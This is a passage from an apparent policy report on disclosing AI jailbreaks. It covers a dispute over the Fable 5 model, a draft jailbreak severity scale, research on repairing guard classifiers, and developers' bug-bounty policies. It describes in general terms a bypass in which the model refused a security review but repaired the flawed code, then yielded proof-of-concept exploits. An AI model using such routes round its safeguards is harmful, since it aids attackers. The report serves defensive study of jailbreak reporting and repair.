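| Did the government accept the launch? | Yes, it gave explicit approval | Anthropic failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity, and released a model it knew people could jailbreak |
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | A call at 1 p.m. on 12 June gave it 90 minutes, with no details of the threat | Officials spent hours that day asking it to withdraw the model |
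| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | No | Yes, Amodei would neither fix the jailbreak nor withdraw the model |
| What was the evidence? | A spoken account of one narrow jailbreak | Findings from a partner that both sides trusted |
| Had a China-linked group used the model? | The White House did not raise Chinese access in its talks with the company | Officials suspected that one had |

Both accounts of the warning could be true, because officials could have argued with Anthropic in the morning and then set a deadline at 1 p.m. The letter came almost three hours after that deadline, so the two sides had a little more time to talk than 90 minutes suggests.

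The disagreement about whether Anthropic refused may come from the same conversations. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and that other models could do the same things, which Anthropic saw as a reason not to withdraw the product. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports Sacks's view that Amodei refused and that the government then acted "reluctantly". Someone who thinks a finding is minor will describe a request for more discussion very differently from someone who thinks it is an emergency.

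The suspicion about China would matter most if it were true, because an attacker would already have had the method. But it is a weak basis for grading the jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes it to a single person familiar with the matter, and Nolan adds that it was unclear what evidence officials had.

### How the models came back

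Senior Anthropic engineers travelled to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. Two days later, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain the order. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other models still on sale had the same ability. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

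The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The two sides also describe this stage differently. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and made it do more. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". These accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because safeguards can be strong overall and still fail to stop one technique. But they give very different impressions of how serious CAISI thought the problem was.

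### Four judgments of one bypass

Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but repaired it when the researchers asked for that instead. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, a process that took several manual steps.

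The planted flaws were useful in the test because a model may have read about the known ones during training. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 also wrote code in one case that showed how to exploit a flaw. Security teams use such code, called a proof of concept, to confirm that a flaw is real and that a patch works, but an attacker can use it as the starting point for an attack. People familiar with Amazon's concerns said the concerns centred on this ability, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

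The government judged the bypass partly by the capabilities the safeguards were meant to restrict. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they had not reached the level of Mythos. On this view, a gap in Fable 5's safeguards is more dangerous than the same gap in a weaker model's, even if the first people to exploit it find nothing remarkable.

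Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had actually produced. It tested whether less capable models could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Many of them, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found them all. All eight models it tested could write the same proof of concept, including Haiku 4.5, which is far weaker than Fable 5.

Those results are good evidence that the examples in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique could do. A tester could check that by using it to request something harder, such as a flaw that no other model can find or a complete attack built from several flaws. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that Fable 5 could not search the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, for every security bug. He added that Amazon did not claim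 otherwise, and that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). The government also ran its own tests, but its letter to Anthropic included no results that the company could check or dispute.

Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that this was a bypass. Defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and an AI model that can't help with this is much less useful to them. In her view the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", and any attempt to fix it would only weaken the model for defence. But Kahn points out that the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could ask for the same repair and learn where the flaw is.

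Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. About 100 security professionals had signed it by 15 June, and nearly 150 soon after. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that defenders needed them. Moussouris wrote that the colleagues who agreed with her had not yet read Amazon's paper. The letter therefore shows how ordinary these tasks seemed to security professionals, but adds little evidence about Amazon's finding.

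### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic's retrained classifier stops the technique over 99% of the time, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. So Moussouris was wrong if "fixed" means stopping the specific technique that Amazon reported.

She was closer to being right about the new classifier's drawback, which is that it also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic did not say how many more, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. A classifier that stopped every request to repair code would also block the technique, but it would be far too disruptive for programmers.

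When the new classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. If those tests were right, an attacker who is turned away from Fable 5 may get much the same help from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards block the request. The new classifier is still useful if somebody might have developed the technique into something worse.

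Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to Herrera and Nolan, but no developer can provide them. In the same month, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If every model has some jailbreak, a government that withdraws a model whenever anyone finds one will end up withdrawing all of them, so it needs a way to tell which jailbreaks are serious.

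### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of such a method in July 2026, developed with Glasswing partners including Amazon. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and scores them on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
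| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many different targets or tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the method into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the method | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

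The grader starts with capability gain. If that score is zero, the grading stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "Informational". Otherwise the grader adds up the four scores, and the total gives a level from 0 to 4. CJS-1 is low, CJS-2 medium, CJS-3 high and CJS-4 critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponisation depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting AI models. For example, a jailbreak that only a very patient prompter could operate, but that finds flaws no human expert would spot, scores high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

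The grader can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak revealed a single exceptionally dangerous flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak rarely works; it can't be fixed soon; or it could combine with another unfixed weakness to create a larger risk.

This one-way rule is a sensible precaution because a company grading its own product has a reason to round down. But the grader still chooses which existing tools to compare the jailbreak with, and that comparison can end the process at zero before the other axes count. The Fable 5 dispute was largely about this comparison. Anthropic's tests would put Amazon's technique at or near zero for capability gain, so it would probably be rated CJS-0, while an official concerned about the power of the underlying model would say that the tests had measured the wrong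 thing.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the comparison with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. It was in a free logging component that a huge number of programs used, and it let attackers take control of many of the servers running those programs.

Suppose someone had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and used it to find the Log4Shell flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it at that time. The jailbreak would have given attackers something valuable that they could not get elsewhere, so it would receive a high severity level.

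Now suppose someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw in the same code. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, and anyone can read about it, so the capability gain is zero and the grading stops at CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but attackers' other tools have improved since the first.

A severity level therefore needs a date, and someone has to check it again later. This could help with the most awkward part of keeping a jailbreak confidential, which is knowing when to stop. A finder and a developer could agree to review the severity level every three months and publish the jailbreak once freely available models can do everything it unlocked. The reviewer would also have to check newer models, because the jailbreak could unlock something new if it works on a more powerful one.

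The example is simpler than most real cases because everyone now knows which tools could find Log4Shell. A grader in 2021 would have had to guess whether an intelligence agency or a criminal group had a private tool that could find it. Anthropic's scale deals with this by counting only the tools and information that attackers can get, but a grader can't test tools that nobody has announced.

### How publication changes the score

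Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity grade, so a finder can't settle the grade before deciding whether to publish. Posting a confidential jailbreak online raises its discoverability score from zero to the maximum, which may move the total up a level even though the jailbreak itself hasn't changed. A low grade given in private is therefore not evidence that publishing would be safe.

The practical approach is to grade a jailbreak twice, first assuming it stays secret and then assuming everyone has it. The difference between the grades is an estimate of how much publication would increase its severity. If the jailbreak provides no capability gain, both grades are CJS-0 and the finder has little reason to delay publication.

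The same increase in level matters more for a jailbreak that was already serious. As an illustration, if each level were five times as bad as the one below and CJS-1 were one unit of harm, CJS-2 would be 5 units, CJS-3 would be 25 and CJS-4 would be 125. Publishing a jailbreak would then add 4 units if it raised the level from CJS-1 to CJS-2, and 100 if it raised the level from CJS-3 to CJS-4.

The draft is unclear about how to score the discoverability of simple jailbreaks that nobody has published. Amazon's technique was easy enough that other people might have found it by accident, which supports a full score. But Amazon, presumably a trusted finder, had kept the method confidential, which supports a score of zero. Evidence on rediscovery suggests giving more weight to how easy the method is, since someone else can find it even if the first finder keeps it secret.

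Anthropic plans to use the grade to decide how quickly to respond, so a confidential jailbreak may get a slower response than a public one. A finder tired of waiting could make a report more urgent by publishing it, which private reporting is supposed to prevent. Anthropic could avoid this by basing its repair deadline on the grade the jailbreak would have if it leaked.

On 26 June, CNAS proposed a rival scale that handles partial publication better. It also has four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth measures whether the jailbreak works for a single question, a long conversation or an extended autonomous task. Diffusion measures how many people can obtain the jailbreak, and it distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing the exact prompt. A finder who describes the general method but withholds the wording can therefore get some credit.

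### Who should do the grading

A developer has the best information for judging how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it can test a reported method on several models within hours. But a developer also loses money if the rating is "critical". Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it grades will have the same credibility problem as a software vendor that scores its own flaws. In Barton-Cooper and Gleave's experience, developers dispute the severity of other people's findings, which suggests that this problem also arises in practice.

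The government can use classified intelligence about attackers and can force a company to act. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process for receiving jailbreak reports, reproducing the jailbreaks, testing them on models from across the industry and grading them. It would also authorise public disclosure, so anyone who reported a jailbreak to it might lose some control over when to publish.

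The Fable 5 episode reflects badly on government grading without such a process. Officials gave Anthropic no written evidence, and one complained to Axios that the administration viewed the company's outside expert, Moussouris, as a "radical Democrat". Her politics have no bearing on what a classifier blocks. A better objection is that Anthropic chose her. She was highly qualified, having helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, but a company choosing its own reviewer could choose someone likely to agree with it.

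An independent panel, like the one Cattell and colleagues propose for disputed flaws, would avoid both problems if neither side picked all its members, but it could be too slow. Fable 5 went offline about a day after Jassy's call to Bessent, so a panel that needed two weeks to read the report couldn't have helped that Friday. To act in time, the panel could give a provisional grade within a day and correct it later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse could also do the grading if it had permanent staff.

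Much of the work of judging severity doesn't require anyone to decide what risk is acceptable. A tester can run the reported technique on Fable 5 and eight other models, count the flaws each finds, and publish the counts without the prompts. The government and the developer could then argue about the right response from the same numbers. In June 2026 Anthropic published such a comparison only after the controls had been lifted, though it had made the general claim on the first night.

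Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let it test new safeguards independently. The president ordered a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities on 2 June, and Anthropic will join it. Anthropic described the July version of its severity scale as an early draft and invited criticism.

Resilient Cyber would prefer to move the work to an industry body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a general scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. Its founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the NSA, as well as Resilient Cyber's writer, who discloses this in the article. Such broad membership makes it harder for one company to write the rules in its own favour, but the members still include people from several of the companies that the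 system would judge.

Whoever grades a jailbreak's severity, the businesses that use the model will have to adjust the grade for how they use it. The same jailbreak might get a garden shop's chatbot to write some unpleasant code, but do far more damage at a company that lets the model change its live servers. Software security has used a common severity score, CVSS, for about two decades, and Resilient Cyber describes how organisations misused it by fixing flaws in order of score without checking whether attackers were using them or could even reach them. The US government recently stopped basing its own repair deadlines on CVSS for this reason. Resilient Cyber expects that most organisations won't adjust jailbreak grades either, because most never adjusted CVSS scores.

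## Whether disclosure gets safeguards fixed, and how fast

Publishing a weakness helps attackers, so publication is easiest to justify when it also gets the weakness fixed sooner. Researchers have measured this effect of disclosure on repair times for ordinary software. For AI safeguards, they have tested repairs in the laboratory, but developers publish very little about how long real repairs take.

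### How vendors respond to publication

The main study of software vendors is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran the Bugtraq mailing list. It estimated that public disclosure of a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. For example, if a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch rose from 1% to 2.5%, its customers' average wait would fall from 100 days to 40.

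Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were faster than closed-source companies. Vendors were slower when CERT/CC had not published the flaw. A post by an unknown finder may therefore put less pressure on a company than a notice from an official body.

The researchers could not choose at random which flaws became public, so some of the difference may have other causes. A flaw may become public early because many people have noticed it, and its vendor might have fixed it quickly anyway. The data also come from the early 2000s, when many vendors were much less used to handling reports.

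In *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) found that vendors reacted quickly to immediate disclosure, but attackers responded too, and attacks became more frequent before declining over time.

Pressure on a vendor can come from government as well as from disclosure. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues found that vendors also patched faster under legislative pressure (*Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, 2012). Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 likewise followed a government order, while the exact method Amazon had found stayed private.

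### Fix times under a deadline

Google's Project Zero mostly relies on the threat of publication. By July 2025 it had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch, so vendors had fixed 95.5% in time. Project Zero also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and that another began releasing security updates twice as often.

The average time to fix a flaw has gone up as well as down. The figures for 2019 to 2021 come from Schoen (2022), a member of the team, and the later averages from the fix times listed in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* and Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*:

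| When Project Zero reported the flaws | Fixed flaws counted | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 199 | 67 |
| 2020 | 87 | 54 |
| 2021 | 63 | 52 |
| June to December 2025 | 37 | 81 |
| January to October 2026 | 57 | 48 |

In the 2025 group, 13 of the 37 fixes took more than 90 days. Three flaws in BigWave, a component of Google's own Pixel phones, took about 200 days each. The 2026 average will probably rise, because on 3 November another 44 flaws were still open and six more had passed their deadline, five of them in Google's Android and Pixel products.

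These samples are small, and Schoen warns that the averages can shift simply because researchers choose different products to examine. Vendors may also treat Project Zero better than other finders, because it has a reputation for good reports and rarely extends a deadline. A student who sets the same 90-day deadline may wait longer.

For most products, outsiders can't see how much of the delay goes into writing a repair and how much into delivering it, but for open-source browsers they can. Schoen followed 75 flaws in Chrome, Firefox and WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari. Most of the delay came after the repair was written. Developers took 9 days on average to produce a public patch, then another 37 to release it to users. For WebKit, the figures were 12 and 61 days.

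### From the patch to the user

A patch protects a computer only after it is installed. Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *The Attack of the Clones*, tracked 1,593 flaws in ten popular Windows programs, using five years of records from 8.4 million computers. It typically took 45 days for half of the vulnerable computers to be patched. The same measure was 18 days for security analysts' computers and 24 days for software developers' computers.

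Nappa and colleagues found that when an exploit appeared, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had been patched. Chrome did best because it updated itself automatically. It was the only program whose patches reached 90% of vulnerable computers for more than 90% of the groups of flaws studied.

Companies haven't become reliably faster since then. Verizon's 2026 data breach report covers more than 13,000 organisations and a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to use. According to CyberScoop, organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fix one fully rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon's analysts thought organisations often had too many flaws to patch and too little time. AI-assisted attacks don't explain the slowdown, because the data predate the recent surge in them, according to Help Net Security's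 *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

Nappa and colleagues also examined 80 flaws in code that two programs shared. The second program's patch came a median of 11 days after the first, and at most 118 days after. During that gap, attackers could study the first patch and attack the other program.

A company that repairs a chatbot on its own servers avoids much of this trouble, since users don't have to install anything and attackers can't compare the old and new code. People who already have the jailbreak will notice that it has stopped working, but others learn almost nothing from the repair. A private report about a hosted chatbot can therefore lead to a fix that protects everyone before attackers know about the problem, which is rarely possible with software that people install themselves.

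### What counts as fixing a safeguard

The garden shop's chatbot once explained how to hurt someone with pesticides. The shop or the company that made the model could respond by adding a rule, retraining the guard model or retraining the main model:

| Repair | What it involves | Likely time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a rule | Block a pattern of words, or add an instruction or example that warns the model about the method | Minutes to days | A new wording may get past it |
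| Retrain the guard model | Train it on examples of the jailbreak and on harmless requests | Days to weeks | It can miss unfamiliar variations and may block more harmless requests |
| Retrain the main model | Teach the model itself to refuse, then test the whole model again | Often months | It is expensive, and the weakness may return in a later version |

A programmer can often remove a software flaw completely by correcting a faulty line of code. A jailbreak, however, exploits a mistake in a boundary that the model learned from examples, and more training moves the boundary without making it exact. A developer who blocks the pesticide phrasing needs to check whether similar phrasings still work and whether customers can still ask how to use pesticides safely.

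Even a good guard model blocks some harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's account of an earlier set of guard models, reports that they raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 per million requests, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A developer can always stop more jailbreaks by accepting more mistaken refusals, so a report that a jailbreak "no longer works" is hard to interpret unless it also gives the change in refusals of harmless requests.

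A developer can no longer repair a model centrally once it releases the weights, the numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't take back the old copies or make people switch. Anyone running a copy can also remove a separate guard model. A jailbreak for a released model may stay useful for as long as people keep the files.

Models that run on phones, such as Apple's, are an intermediate case because the manufacturer can send an update but users still have to install it. Willis similarly considers ordinary software fixed only once the user has installed the update.

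### Can a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks?

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google left jailbreaks out of the reward programme for AI flaws that it announced in October 2025. According to the article, Google regards jailbreaks as a long-term problem but still encourages people to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

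Many companies share Google's reluctance to treat jailbreaks as ordinary flaws. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that the policies covered jailbreaks only 27% of the time, compared with 91% for flaws that violate ordinary security goals such as keeping data private. They call it an open question whether AI models can be "patched". They also describe an earlier case in which researchers reported a weakness to several makers of language software, most of whom did not fix it at the time. That case shows that companies may ignore a report, but it doesn't show that the weakness was impossible to fix.

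The best support for Barton-Cooper and Gleave comes from an experiment on quick repairs. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gave the defender one successful example of each of six known jailbreak methods. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each method, aimed at many different harmful requests. The researchers trained a guard model on these imitations and on harmless requests.

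The retrained guard model cut the success rate of the same six methods by 99.6%. The researchers also tested altered versions of each method, to represent attackers who adapt after a repair, and the success rate of those fell by 93.6%. They also had a language model write rules to block patterns of text, which worked well against the original methods but much less well against the altered versions. Every type of repair increased refusals of harmless requests, and retraining the guard model increased them the least.

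A developer may not need to retrain anything to make a first response to a disclosed attack. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a system that stores examples of safe responses to known attacks. When a request arrives, the system finds the most similar examples and gives them to the model along with the request. Four examples of an attack cut its average success rate to below 10% on three open models, and the system could find the right examples among as many as 50,000. But at a 10% success rate, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of getting through at least once, so the method looks like a stopgap for a developer to use while it retrains the guard model.

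These experiments test a repair soon after it is made, but new jailbreaks keep appearing. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week, using its own labels for the new requests instead of labels from paid workers. Over the whole period, it missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging one harmless request in a thousand. This worked because popular jailbreaks changed gradually, so most new ones were similar enough to old ones that the detector could already identify them.

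Self-training fails when an attack method is completely new, because the detector labels it harmless and is then trained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues built a second detector for such cases. It takes the suspicious part of a request, combines it with other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers them. This detector made more mistakes overall, but it caught some new attacks the first one missed.

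A finder's report is therefore most useful when the method is new. A developer that retrains its guard model every week may catch a slight variation on a popular jailbreak without a report. For a new method, one good example may be enough to start a repair, but someone has to supply it. A public post gives the example to every developer at once, but private sharing among developers can do the same without also giving it to attackers.

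None of these experiments tested the new defence against attackers who could study it and spend weeks trying to beat it. Peng and colleagues prepared their altered attacks in advance, and Piet and colleagues assumed attackers were not trying to get around the detector. The main example from a working product is Anthropic's Fable 5 classifier, and the figures for its success come from Anthropic itself.

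An embargo only has to last long enough to repair the reported jailbreak. On the available evidence, a developer can often do that for a hosted model in days or weeks. Google is right that the general weakness needs long-term work, because each repair leaves other jailbreaks possible and guard models become outdated, but that is a poor reason to ignore individual reports.

### A calculation with invented numbers

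The choice between publishing, reporting privately and saying nothing depends on how quickly each leads to a fix and how much harm attackers do in the meantime. A simple calculation, using only invented numbers, can show how speed and harm interact.

Suppose only the finder knows about a jailbreak. Attackers rediscover it at a rate of 0.1 a month, or about a 10% chance in the first month. Once they have it, they do 1 unit of harm a month. If the jailbreak becomes public, many more people can use it, and the harm rises to 10 units a month. The calculation covers 12 months.

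Call the rediscovery rate r, the monthly harm after a secret rediscovery s, and the monthly harm after publication p. The chance that attackers have still not found the jailbreak after t months is e^(−rt). The expected harm at that moment is therefore s × (1 − e^(−rt)) a month. Adding this up over m months of secrecy, and then adding k months in which the jailbreak is public but not fixed, gives

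expected harm = s × [m − (1 − e^(−rm)) / r] + p × k.

If the finder publishes immediately and the developer fixes the jailbreak in half a month, the harm is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If the finder reports it privately and the fix takes two months, the harm is 2 − (1 − e^(−0.2)) / 0.1, or about 0.2. If the finder says nothing and no fix comes, the harm over 12 months of secrecy is about 5, by the same formula.

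Two other cases change the assumptions. In one, no fix exists and a finder who reports privately publishes everything after three months. In the other, every attacker already knows about the jailbreak, so the harm is 10 units a month from the start whatever the finder does:

| Situation | Publish immediately | Report privately | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers don't know yet, and the developer can fix it | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |
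| Attackers don't know yet, and no fix exists | 120 | 90 | 5 |
| All attackers already know, and the developer can fix it | 5 | 20 | 120 |

Each option does best in one row, so people who argue for different options may be imagining different situations. Private reporting does much better in the first row, even though the fix takes four times as long. Publishing immediately would match it only if the developer left a private report unfixed for about a year.

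The software evidence doesn't change that result. If publication made the fix two and a half times as fast, as Arora and colleagues' estimate suggests, the two-month repair would take 0.8 months. Publishing would then cause 8 units of harm, compared with 0.2 for a private report. But if all attackers already knew about the weakness, publishing would still be better, causing 8 units of harm compared with 20 for a private report.

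The second row shows the danger of promising to publish everything at a deadline. Under that promise, private reporting leads to 0.2 units of harm if a fix exists and 90 if it doesn't. For a finder who isn't sure which is true, reporting is worse on average than saying nothing once the chance that no fix exists is above about 5%. Project Zero published about 4.5% of the flaws it reported without a patch, but patches usually followed soon after, so those flaws didn't stay public and unfixed for nine months. Nobody has a comparable figure for jailbreaks.

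The finder can avoid most of this danger by publishing only a general account at the deadline. If the account gave attackers no help, the harm in the second row would fall from 90 to about 5, the same as if the finder had said nothing, and the public would know about the weakness.

Publishing the exact prompt is still risky after a partial repair. Suppose the two-month repair removes 94% of the harm, close to the drop in success on altered attacks in Peng and colleagues' experiment. If the finder then publishes the prompt, the remaining 6% of the public harm continues for ten months and adds 6 units. The total is 6.2, which is worse than saying nothing. If the prompt stays private, the total is only about 0.5. The real difference could be larger or smaller because harm need not fall in proportion to the success rate. For example, attackers who can easily retry may still get what they want.

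The length of the embargo matters less than these choices, at least while the jailbreak stays secret. One month of secrecy causes 0.05 units of harm, and three months cause 0.4. Harm grows faster than the length of the embargo because a longer wait gives attackers both a better chance of finding the jailbreak and more time to use it.

The calculation treats the repair time as fixed, but a developer may work faster when it expects publication. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, includes this response in an economic model. In the model, a vendor usually patches later than is best for society, so an authority can reduce total harm by shortening the period before disclosure. They also found that a longer period doesn't always lead to a better patch. These results support deadlines when a vendor could act faster, but less so when no repair exists,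 because pressure can't produce one.

### The missing measurements

Most of the numbers a finder would need for a real jailbreak are unknown, including the rediscovery rate and the monthly harm from a secret jailbreak or a public one. The tenfold difference in the example could be far too small, since attacks on some software flaws grew much more than that after disclosure. It could also be too large if attackers already have equally good methods. The harm from a public jailbreak may also fall over time instead of staying at 10 units a month.

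The chance that no fix exists is also unknown, as is the share of harm that remains after a typical fix. The calculation leaves out the downside of refusing harmless requests and the benefits of telling the public, such as letting customers choose a safer product.

Repair times would be the easiest of these to measure, because developers already know when they received each report and when they changed the safeguard. If developers or a clearinghouse published repair times, researchers could compare how quickly developers fix jailbreaks they learned about privately and jailbreaks that first appeared on social media. Researchers would need to match the jailbreaks by severity and difficulty of repair, since a developer may fix a public jailbreak sooner simply because it was easier to fix.

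## Whether a finder can report without legal or contractual risk

Under coordinated disclosure, finders are expected to tell the developer first. This is fair if somebody reads the report and the developer doesn't punish the finder for the testing. If nobody reads it, the report does no more good than staying silent, and the finder has still revealed testing that probably broke the developer's terms of use.

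### A report to the right address

When Barton-Cooper reported the chemical weapon jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, he followed the company's instructions but got only an automated reply, although xAI's *Trust & Safety* page promises, "We take every report seriously." xAI's security.txt, a standard file that tells researchers where to send reports, directs jailbreaks to the safety team instead of the bounty programme.

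Barton-Cooper couldn't tell from the automated reply whether anyone had read the email or fixed the jailbreak. A finder in that position can't judge when it would be safe to publish even a general account.

Google's reporting routes have similar problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons that Google recommends for jailbreaks. They could mark an answer as unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and couldn't track the report. A separate form for unlawful content carries a warning that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither route let them describe the method behind a jailbreak, which a developer needs for a lasting fix.

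### What 264 companies accept

Piao and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on reporting channels. They identified 264 distinct AI companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine categories, from chatbots to data-science software. They looked for each company's disclosure policy in security.txt files, on bounty platforms and through search engines, then checked the company's website.

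The study found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36%. Only 8% of companies that make the underlying models had no channel, compared with 68% of data-science platforms. Someone who finds a weakness in a leading chatbot can therefore usually find a channel for reporting it, although it may be the wrong one for a jailbreak.

The other 168 companies had policies or at least a contact address. Piao and colleagues searched these documents for AI terms and found that 48 of the full 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI weaknesses. They divided the relevant text into 422 excerpts and labelled each by subject. Two researchers first labelled the same 100 excerpts separately, and their agreement was 0.816 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

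The percentages for particular weaknesses rest on small numbers:

| Weakness | Times accepted | Times excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (hidden text that hijacks a user's AI) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

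The 27% for jailbreaks is three policies out of eleven, so two more acceptances would have raised it to 45%. Of all 264 companies, about 1% expressly accepted jailbreaks. Most of the others said nothing either way, which doesn't always mean they would refuse a report. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy never mentioned AI.

The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, before Anthropic opened its programme for cyber jailbreaks. Still, they treat jailbreaks and model extraction very differently. Jailbreaks mostly threaten people outside the company, but extraction threatens the company's own intellectual property, which Piao and colleagues suggest is why companies accept extraction reports.

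### Are abuse risks part of the product?

Google treated such reports separately for a different reason, stating in its rules that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features". A chatbot that can write a persuasive letter can also write a persuasive scam, and programmers can't remove one ability without damaging the other. Piao and colleagues compare this to a spell-checker, which nobody expects to stop correcting the grammar of abusive letters.

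*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, by two Google employees (Brown and Jaycox, 2024), gives three more specific reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of the bounty. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who uses it. Google pays the first person to report a bug, but it's hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks. OpenAI has likewise argued that model safety problems are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

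The argument about sessions works for a rude joke but not for a poison recipe, which could harm someone outside the session. The difficulty with duplicates is real, but a company can avoid much of it by paying for a result instead of pricing every clever phrasing. OpenAI, for example, now offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak in its biology bounty. 0DIN, a Mozilla-backed bounty for flaws in other companies' models, also puts a price on jailbreaks. Its *Program Scope* lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and $15,000 for working out a model's internal numbers.

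A company can reasonably decline to pay for every jailbreak, because the supply is endless, but that is a poor reason to make severe ones hard to report. It can accept a report and give it a tracking number without promising money.

OpenAI's rules also make the distinction look less principled. The safety bounty OpenAI (2026) announced in March covers answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, but not jailbreaks. Both involve getting a model to produce text it should not produce, and OpenAI may have to retrain a model or filter to stop either.

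### The main developers' rules

Five large developers had the following arrangements, according to their own pages and to Barton-Cooper and Gleave:

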